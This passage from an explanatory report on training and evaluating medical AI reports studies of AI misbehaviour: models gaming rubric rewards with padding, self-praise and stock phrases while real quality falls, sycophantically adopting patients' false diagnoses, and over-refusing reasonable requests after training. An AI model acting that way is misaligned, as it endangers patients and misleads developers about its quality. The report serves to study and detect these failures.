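| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something in an answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, adding more claims that could be wrong. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating fell slightly, so a developer who judged safety by counting disclaimers would have wrongly reported a large gain.

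The judges were models instructed to value conciseness, so part of the overall fall may reflect that instruction. A patient with an emergency needs a short answer more than a doctor preparing a lecture does. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though no physician or patient confirmed it.

The result also makes the HealthBench gains in the previous section less convincing as evidence of better answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, training raised the model's score from 21.2 to 30.8, but judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly lower overall (4.41, down from 4.64).

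*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger fall on criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using the total points as the reward, then tested it on these physicians' criteria, HealthBench's consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training. The model's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that reply, one of which required that an emergency referral not get lost in a wordy answer. In another reply, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

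Most of the decline happened early in training. When the researchers repeated the training and saved more checkpoints, the model's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who first checked the model halfway through would have detected the decline only after most of it had occurred.

The exact size of the fall depends on the judge, which was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it did worse on complex responses. The fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8, with a judge from the same family as the training verifier, which is a good reason to choose the second verifier from a different model family.

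### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that fail to name important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missing referral with easier items. Its researchers tested this by keeping the wording of every criterion but grouping the criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

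Their full method, which also gives each group a description of what would make an answer fail, scored 36.8. The score on ordinary rubrics also rose, to 35.0. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing or penalising some unhelpful ones did not help, and the score was 25.3. Tripling may have been too little. In the previous section's worked example, the referral needed more than nine times the weight of a lesser item to outweigh any combination of lesser items.

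The same experiments also support the other explanation. The researchers added one criterion to the ordinary rubric, asking the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This alone raised the score to 34.2, about as much as grouping did, and adding it to the full method gave 43.1. The new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so some of the gain comes from training the model on what the evaluation measures. A developer should still make both changes, since they take little effort and their gains seem to add up. They don't fully solve the problem, because even 43.1 is well below the untrained model's 54.1.

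A model trained to imitate high-scoring example answers did better on this measure, reaching 66.3 on the physicians' criteria. It improved its HealthBench score about as much as the full method did, but lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test made from medical licensing questions. *ClinAlign* also found that gains from imitation did not carry over to new questions. An imitation-only model is therefore a useful comparison, because reinforcement learning that cannot beat it adds risk without any benefit.

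Developers can look for a bad reward before training starts. In one study, researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, which was scored out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary rubric | Groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
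| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the ordinary rubric, removing an answer's most important advice and naming one extra item could raise its score by about six points. A clinician can make such edits in an afternoon to test a reward, and a reward that scores the worse answer higher is not ready for training.

### Dating the start of the problem

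It is hard to study when reward hacking begins because nobody knows all of a real verifier's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding flaws themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with a verifier that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, and kept a separate score without the bonus. The model began exploiting a bonus for blessing phrases at about step 68, one for particular words at step 91 and one for praising its own answer at step 460. It never learned to exploit a bonus for an unusual format.

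The model found a flaw in the reward sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared often in good answers. This is a problem in medicine, where good advice often comes with kind words. Rewarding self-praise harmed performance the most. That model's final HealthBench score was 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus.

Wang and colleagues also tested ways of detecting the problem from the training logs. Two simple monitors that examined each step separately missed it in all three HealthBench runs. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones identified when the problem began to within seven steps in each run. An answer that ends with good wishes looks harmless by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when most answers end that way and few did before. The experiment used one small model and one planted flaw at a time,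 so a real verifier with several overlapping flaws would be a harder test.

In all three projects, the score that training optimized kept rising after an independent measure had levelled off or fallen. The runs used different models and settings, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but in most cases the independent measure stopped improving well before training ended.

### Agreeing with the patient

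Sycophancy can arise even when every rater is sincere. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because a reply that assumes the user is right seems more helpful. If a patient attributes his chest tightness to sleeping in an awkward position, a rater who cannot examine him may prefer the reply that accepts his explanation. Training then makes the system more likely to agree with patients, including when they are wrong.

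Users' ratings carry a greater risk. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after signals of users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, had made the model more sycophantic. These signals record whether someone liked a reply, and a frightened patient may well like being told that nothing is wrong. A developer who adds users' ratings to the reward used to train a medical system should therefore check their effect on false beliefs separately from their effect on satisfaction.

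*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025) tested whether models would accept a premise they had the knowledge to reject. The requests treated two names for one drug as different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant of the five models, refused only 21. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so an exam on drug names would not have revealed the problem.

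GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests, for the right reason, when they were told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first. After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama3-8B complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance. In a clinical system, refusing a quarter of reasonable requests would be a serious source of omissions, although 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate well.

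Newer models adopt a patient's wrong diagnosis less often, but they still do it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read the symptoms and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three further turns without adding any medical facts. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, whereas the older Gemma-3-27B accepted invented diseases half the time.

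Counting only the times a model agreed with the patient understates how unstable the diagnoses were. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about plausible alternatives, usually to something the patient had not suggested. The diagnosis changed more often when a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease than it did with most patients who named one. The patients had given no new information to justify these changes, though some may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard and the models' first diagnosis was often wrong.

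*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials on medical questions with verified answers. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the claim was part of the opening question. These rates are probably lower than in tests with three challenges because the questions were easier and the user challenged the model only once. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, the models abandoned it in 6.3% of challenges.

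Every claim in this test was false, and the odds that a model went along with one were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. A tool for clinicians therefore needs test cases in which the clinician is mistaken, even though deferring to a doctor is often sensible. Results also varied more between questions than between models, so a dozen selectively chosen questions could make almost any model look safe.

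These experiments mostly tested finished models, so they cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from human feedback. Medical training does not always increase sycophancy. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma-3-27B, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about plausible alternatives, while the original changed it in 79.2%. A developer has to run the same cases on its model before and after training to learn what effect the training had.

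### Long, confident and reassuring answers

Training can greatly amplify raters' slight preference for a style. Suppose raters compare replies that are equally good medically and choose the more reassuring one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives reassurance an extra score of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model in the previous section multiplies the odds of a reassuring reply by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If half the starting model's replies were reassuring, 88% of the trained model's would be. If raters chose the more reassuring reply 60% of the time, the share would be 98%.

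The same reasoning applies to length and confidence. A rater who never learns the outcome cannot penalise "It's a muscle strain" for being wrong, and may find it clearer than "It could be a strain, but I can't rule out your heart." Warmth is also a risk. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer validated incorrect beliefs more often.

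A developer can check for these preferences by rewriting a reply so that only its length, confidence or tone changes, and comparing the rewards. Any consistent difference is a preference that training will amplify. To check whether a model's confidence is justified, the developer also needs cases with known outcomes. If only 70% of the diagnoses it describes as "almost certain" are correct, its wording is misleading, even if doctors like it.

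Shortening the answers does not stop the model from leaving out what matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their score on the physicians' criteria, which went from 26.0 to 27.1. It is more useful to record where the emergency referral appears, and to count a referral in the tenth paragraph as missing.

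### What to check at each checkpoint

Before feedback training begins, the developer collects test cases that will never enter the training data, has clinicians agree on the critical actions for each, and records the model's results on them. A reasonable set might include 300 emergencies and 300 harmless cases that resemble them. A separate set has to remain unused until final validation, because the checkpoint that scores best out of many on the first set may have done so by chance.

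At every checkpoint, a second verifier from a different model family scores the same replies that the training verifier scored. The developer compares the two sets of rewards and calculates the exploitation rate. Checks every 25 steps would have caught the early falls described above.

The developer also counts critical omissions separately from the total score. If the untrained model omits the referral in 15 of the 300 emergencies, a later count of 20 could easily be due to chance, but a count of 30 almost certainly is not. The developer counts unnecessary referrals in the harmless cases too, since a model can eliminate omissions by sending everyone to hospital. To judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile, the developer weights the two harms by their recorded ratio and adjusts for the rate of emergencies among real patients.

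To test for sycophancy, the developer writes several versions of each emergency that differ only in what the user believes. For example, a man with a tight chest might offer no explanation, say he slept funny, or say he thinks it is his heart. The last version is needed because a model that has learned to contradict patients is also dangerous. Another version, in which the user expresses only mild doubt after the first reply, tests whether the model sticks to its advice. Repeating the version with no explanation shows how often the advice changes by chance.

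Suppose the model makes the referral in 190 of 200 neutral versions and in 170 of the 200 versions that mention sleeping funny. That difference could come from 22 cases losing the referral and two gaining it. If the belief had no effect, losses and gains would be about equal, so 22 losses against two gains is clear evidence of sycophancy.

Physicians cannot read every reply at every checkpoint. A panel of physicians who took no part in writing the rubrics should compare answers from the untrained and trained models at the first checkpoint, about halfway through, and before the developer accepts a final version. They should judge blind, like the original raters, and without seeing the rubric. At the answer lengths in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, each physician would need roughly ten hours to read 100 pairs. Physicians should also check every omission the automatic count finds, plus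 a random sample of the replies it passes, to see what it misses.

The developer should write the stopping rule before seeing any results, because a rising reward is a tempting reason to continue. A workable rule is to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint if any of the following happens:

- critical omissions exceed the untrained model's count by more than the agreed margin at two checkpoints in a row;
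- the second verifier's reward has not risen for four checkpoints while the training reward has;
- a false belief costs more referrals than it did before training;
- the physicians rate the trained model's answers as less safe.

The numbers are a starting point for the developer to adjust, since no study has established the best values. Knowing which check failed also helps the developer locate the fault.

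| Result | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The second verifier rejects new credits | Training verifier | Replace it, or split and reword the criteria it misreads |
| Both verifiers approve, but physicians do not | Rubric, or how it adds up points | Add the missing faults, and group or gate the critical items |
| Advice changes with the user's belief | Preference data or users' ratings | Add cases with false and true beliefs, and reduce the weight of approval |
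| Omissions fall, but unnecessary referrals soar | Balance of rewards | Strengthen the penalty in harmless cases |

After developers repair the reward, they should restart training from a checkpoint that passed every check. The latest checkpoint already has the faulty behavior, and training with the new reward may take a long time to remove it.

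## Testing the system before it affects patients

Once a checkpoint passes every check, the developer freezes it and tests the whole product, including the system prompt, any search tools and the screen that patients or clinicians see. Inexpensive tests come first, because a system that fails them should never reach a patient. Each later test is more realistic but takes more time and money. The table lists the tests in order, with example pass marks for a system that decides whether chest tightness needs emergency care.

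| Test | Reference standard | Repeats and subgroups | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Published answer key | Three or more runs, results by specialty | No worse than before feedback training |
| Past records from other hospitals | What later records show | Several runs, results by hospital, age, sex and language | Under 1% of emergencies missed, with 95% confidence |
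| Simulated patients | The illness written into the case | Ten conversations per case, including vague and mistaken patients | No emergency missed in any conversation |
| Real users with invented illnesses | Next step agreed by doctors | Many cases, several people for each, results by education | Better choices than people make with their usual sources |
| Shadow deployment | Follow-up of every patient | A repeated sample of live cases, results by site | Alarm rate within the range the clinic can handle |
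| Prospective study | Blinded chart review some weeks later | Results by patient group, with a count of those excluded | Serious errors below an agreed limit |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes measured identically in both groups | Subgroups chosen in advance | Better than usual care, or worse by no more than an agreed margin |

The developer should write down each pass mark before running the test, for the same reason that it writes the stopping rule before training.

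### How many emergencies a test needs

A system that misses none of the emergencies in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p and the n emergencies are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

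p ≈ 3/n

If a system misses none of 30 emergencies in testing, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. To claim a rate under 1%, the developer needs 299 emergencies with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two.

These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail such a test. A system that misses 0.5% of emergencies satisfies the claim, but it has a 78% chance of missing at least one of 299. A developer who expects a rate near the limit should plan a larger test from the start that allows a few misses, because adding cases after seeing a bad result invalidates the calculation.

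The miss rate has to be estimated separately for each subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 emergencies involve women over 75, the system could catch all 30 and still have a true miss rate of 10% in that group. Supporting the 1% claim separately for four groups takes about 1,200 emergencies. A test needs fewer harmless cases, because unnecessary referrals are common. If a system refers 30 of 300 harmless cases, its true rate of unnecessary referrals is probably between 7% and 14%.

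### Why rewordings do not count as new cases

Having a model reword 30 emergencies ten times each is faster than writing 300, but it covers fewer kinds of emergency. Suppose the system always misses heart attacks that feel like indigestion, and these make up 5% of all emergencies. A set of 30 independent cases has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of containing none of them. Rewording the cases leaves that chance at 21%, because ten descriptions of crushing chest pain still don't include indigestion. With 300 independent cases, the chance is less than one in a million.

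A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases when each of k cases appears in m versions:

effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results are within a case. It is 0 if the versions behave like unrelated cases and 1 if the system always gets every version of a case right or every version wrong. For 30 cases in ten versions each, a ρ of 0.5 gives an effective number of about 55, so a perfect result supports a claim of "under 5.5%" at best. Because ρ cannot be estimated from a perfect result, the cautious choice is to count 30 cases.

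Rewordings and repeated runs help measure consistency. If a system sends a patient who needs hospital care to hospital in nine runs out of ten, that patient has a 10% risk of being missed. A single run would probably not reveal this risk, but ten runs would reveal it 65% of the time. The developer should report how many cases had at least one miss as well as the average miss rate. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks come from 100 cases, and the number of cases limits how far its results generalise.

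### Question benchmarks

Exam questions test whether a system has the medical knowledge it needs, and can show that feedback training has damaged that knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how the system uses it. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 answered every matching question correctly on a prenatal diagnosis exam. On questions based on a patient's history and test results, however, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician.

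The test cases should also come from the place where the AI will be used, because good advice depends on the local health system. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. Panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, partly on whether the advice suited the setting.

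A benchmark's scoring rule can affect the result as much as the model does. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases in stages, from first symptoms to treatment, and collected 16,254 responses. In the early stage, which asks for a differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms), the models' failure rates often exceeded 80%. This does not necessarily mean that they suggested the wrong illness four times out of five, because the failure rate depends on how answers are scored.

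Each question required selecting every correct option from a list, and an answer counted as a failure if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 80% of such questions, because 0.85^10 ≈ 0.20. The models' accuracy, averaged across all the stages, was 81% to 90%. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests, so the early stage was harder, but by much less than the failure rate suggests.

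All-or-nothing scoring also measures harm poorly, because leaving out a heart attack and adding a harmless muscle strain both count as one failure. A developer should instead count how often a dangerous condition is missing from the list. Rao and colleagues did not test clinicians, so nobody knows how many of these questions a doctor would have failed.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, also reported a more favourable result, that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would inflate their scores. But the researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off, which probably lowered the scores. The number of responses implies that the researchers put 258 questions to each of 21 models three times, but the questions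 concern only 29 patients.

### Past records from other hospitals

Past patient records let a developer test the system on real illnesses at no risk to patients. The records should come from hospitals that supplied no training data, because a model can learn one hospital's habits, such as which patients its doctors send for a scan. The system should meet the pass mark at every hospital tested, not just on average, because a good average can include a hospital where the system performs badly.

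Test cases must include only what was known when the advice would have been given. A chart for a man with chest tightness may mention a blood test for heart damage, which doctors order when they already suspect a heart attack. If the test case includes that line, the system can use the doctor's suspicion as a clue. As with clinicians' labels, the reference standard should draw on later admissions and death records, so that it includes emergencies the doctors missed.

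CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency room patients. Real cases are better evidence than exam questions, but clinicians write hospital notes, and they have already asked the right questions and left out irrelevant details. A system that reads such notes well may do worse when a patient writes "my chest feels kinda tight".

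### Simulated patients

A simulated patient, played by an actor or another language model, reveals facts only when asked, so the developer can test whether the system asks the right questions. The developer can also include rare emergencies that a clinic might see once a year. The case writer chooses the illness, so the correct diagnosis is certain, but the symptoms may fit it more neatly than a real patient's would.

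Several systems have done well at this stage. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, each spanning several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management decisions non-inferior to the physicians', meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

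These results support further testing, but they cannot justify releasing the system, because simulated patients usually describe their illness clearly and have no reason to ignore its advice.

### Tests with real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of how members of the public fare when they use a chatbot for medical advice. The Oxford experiment randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the sources they would normally use at home. Each participant read about an invented illness, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five next steps, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Two participants described the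 same headache to a chatbot and got opposite advice.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 43% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used their normal sources, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot. The two groups chose the right step about equally often.

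The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they worked alone, often because people left out symptoms. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition roughly 34 points less often than the conversations did. The chatbots had offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Even alone, the models chose the wrong next step 44% of the time, so better conversations could not have fixed most of the errors in that choice.

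Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They matched 236 exam questions to the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than people, and their scores were only weakly related to how well people chose the next step and unrelated to how well people named conditions. With ten scenarios, the estimates of these relationships are imprecise, but the gap in average performance is clear. The simulated patients also varied too little for repeated runs to add much information. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs gave the right next step or all ten gave a wrong one.

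The most common objection is that the models were old. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. The Croatian news report *Umjetna inteligencija se loše 'igra doktora'* (tportal) notes that better versions had largely replaced those models by the time the study came out. A family doctor who co-wrote the study replied in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard) that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

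The objection is right that 43% is not a reliable estimate of a current chatbot's performance, but it is a weaker reason to skip tests with people. The 2024 models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would have helped little with that task. A newer model might ask better questions and explain itself more clearly, but a developer has to test it with people to find out. The participants were also not ill, and a frightened person might read the replies more carefully or less carefully than they did.

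A much larger study with real symptoms suggests that better questions do help. In *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), Google randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot built on Gemini Flash 2.0. Four versions asked follow-up questions, and one let the user lead the conversation. Each of the four included the illness that a healthcare provider later diagnosed in its five suggestions more often than the user-led version did. Clinicians also reviewed the conversations and ranked SymptomAI's list against lists from two colleagues, without knowing which was which. They ranked SymptomAI's first 53% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

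The clinicians could not ask their own questions, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The reference standard was the diagnosis that participants reported two weeks later, so it covers only people who saw a provider and answered the survey. Someone who stayed at home with a heart attack would not appear in it. The study supports letting the system ask questions, but it provides little evidence about under-triage.

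Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises another favourable study, in which Cotte and colleagues tracked what patients intended to do and what care they sought after using a symptom checker. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. Measuring what people did is an advantage over asking them about invented illnesses. Without a comparison group, though, such changes could also come from symptoms that got better or worse in the meantime.

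### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its outputs. The developer learns whether the data arrive on time, how many alarms the system raises in an ordinary week, and whether the patients resemble those in earlier tests. The test cannot show how clinicians would respond to the alarms.

Running the system in shadow is also a slow way to measure the miss rate. If 2% of people with chest tightness are having a heart attack, the developer needs about 15,000 people to observe 299 heart attacks. A clinic that hears from 50 such people a week would need almost six years. The developer can pool several clinics, or use past records to measure the miss rate and a few weeks in shadow to check the alarm rate. The example system from the first section should raise about 116 alarms per 1,000 people, so 300 alarms per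 1,000 would mean something had changed.

The reference standard again comes from later records. The clinic also needs a rule for cases where the hidden system flags an emergency and the doctor is about to send the patient home, because saying nothing would be hard to defend. A clinician outside the care team can review the most urgent alarms within minutes and step in if one looks correct. If that happens, the developer records that the case was no longer a pure shadow test.

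A consumer chatbot answers users directly, so its developer can't test a new version by hiding its answers from a doctor. Instead, the developer can send copies of live messages to the new version while the old version replies, provided users have agreed to this. Comparing the answers shows where the two versions differ, but not which one was right.

### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) provides the most detailed prospective evidence for a diagnostic chatbot. At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 adults chatted with the chatbot, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a summary and the transcript. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if there was a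 risk of harm.

No conversation had to be stopped, but by the 3/n rule, up to 3% of such conversations might still need stopping. The supervisors spoke up three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives higher numbers from the version published in The Lancet, with clinical clarifications in five cases and one hallucination (a false statement by the model). Both counts are for AMIE used with a physician, so a clinic that removed the physician would be using an untested system.

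Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. The physicians' chart review is a much better reference standard than a patient's memory, but it was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the chart mostly recorded the opinion of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE's accuracy was slightly lower but still high for the 46 patients with a confirming test, so its influence on clinicians probably does not explain the result.

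Eight physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. This was a small shadow test, because the researchers had hidden AMIE's plans from everyone involved in care. The physicians found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The result is creditable for AMIE, which could not examine patients or read their records, while the clinicians could do both and often had AMIE's summary as well. But finding no significant difference among 98 patients does not show that AMIE matched the clinicians on diagnostic quality or safety. To show that, the researchers would have had to choose in advance the largest difference that would still count as equivalent.

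The blinding was also incomplete. Raters tried to guess which plan came from AMIE in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

Of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had read the summary in time, 33 described the system as helpful. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one called it somewhat harmful because mentioning lymphoma as a possibility might have frightened the patient. Patients were more sceptical than the actors in earlier simulations had been, and fewer than half thought the system would keep their information confidential.

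The study provides almost no evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already directed them elsewhere. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone without a computer. Halfway through, they switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results combine two systems. Neither model had extra medical training, and clinicians' feedback had shaped only AMIE's instructions, so the study is not evidence that training on such feedback makes advice safer.

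### Randomised trials

A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to the system or to usual care, so that any difference in their outcomes comes from the system. It is the only test in the sequence that can show whether patients are better off. The Oxford experiment used random assignment but had no patients, and the SymptomAI experiment compared versions of a chatbot with one another.

Trials need very large numbers to detect rare harms. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

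n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose usual care misses 2 heart attacks per 1,000 people with chest tightness and the system halves that number. A trial would need about 23,500 people per group to detect the difference. It would need only about 390 per group to detect a rise from 43% to 53% in the share of people who go to the right place for care. A trial of ordinary size should therefore measure whether people go to the right place for care, and the developer should use the earlier tests to limit the risk of missed emergencies.

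If a trial assigns some patients to care with the system and others to care without it, clinicians who have used the system may also treat the other patients differently, which makes the two groups more alike. Researchers can avoid this by assigning clinicians or whole clinics instead. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, compared clinicians who had an AI tool with colleagues who did not.

Google has begun a randomised trial of the kind AMIE still lacks. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced the US trial with the healthcare provider Included Health. It compares conversational AI with standard practice for patients who have agreed to take part. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the trial as ongoing. Google has not published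 results, so the best current evidence for AMIE is still the study of 98 patients in Boston. Regulators often accept weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and a hospital may have to decide whether it will accept weaker evidence too.

### What a study has to report

Four reporting standards tell researchers what to include when they publish these tests. They are checklists for different kinds of study.

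| Standard | Kind of study | What researchers have to describe |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the cases came from, who was excluded, how the reference standard was set, and results for different groups |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or testing of a language model | The exact model and date, prompts and settings, and who judged the outputs and how |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use by clinicians | How people used the system, what errors and harms occurred, and any changes to it during the study |
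| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The system's version, how it received its inputs, how its output affected decisions, and an analysis of its errors |

A hospital can use the same lists to question a vendor. If a company claims its product missed no emergencies, the hospital should ask how many independent emergencies it tested, who classified them as emergencies, and whether the tested version is the one for sale. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM and disclosed that the model changed halfway through their study. Without that disclosure, readers could not allow for the change. The standards do not set a minimum number of cases or a pass mark, so a study of 30 emergencies can satisfy every item and still leave a 10% miss rate possible.

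## Regulatory requirements in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The tests in the previous section are good practice, but the law requires them only for some products. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask much the same questions in the same order, starting with whether the software is a medical device. If it is, they then ask which risk class it is in, what evidence the maker needs before selling it, and what the maker must do afterwards. The later questions do not apply to software that is not a device, so makers have a strong incentive to keep their products outside the definition.

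### When software is a device in the United States

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from evidence such as labelling and advertising. The same language model can therefore fall under different rules if one company sells it as a triage service and another sells it as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis.

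In 2016, Congress took some software out of the definition, including part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. The exemption applies only if the software meets all four of these criteria:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring instrument;
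- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as guidelines;
- it supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device. Independent review is the difficult criterion for a language model to meet. A heart-risk score built from five published factors can display all five, but the reasons and citations a language model prints may not be what produced its answer. The exemption relies on this review, but review helps more with wrong advice than with missing advice, and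 most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

### What changed in January 2026

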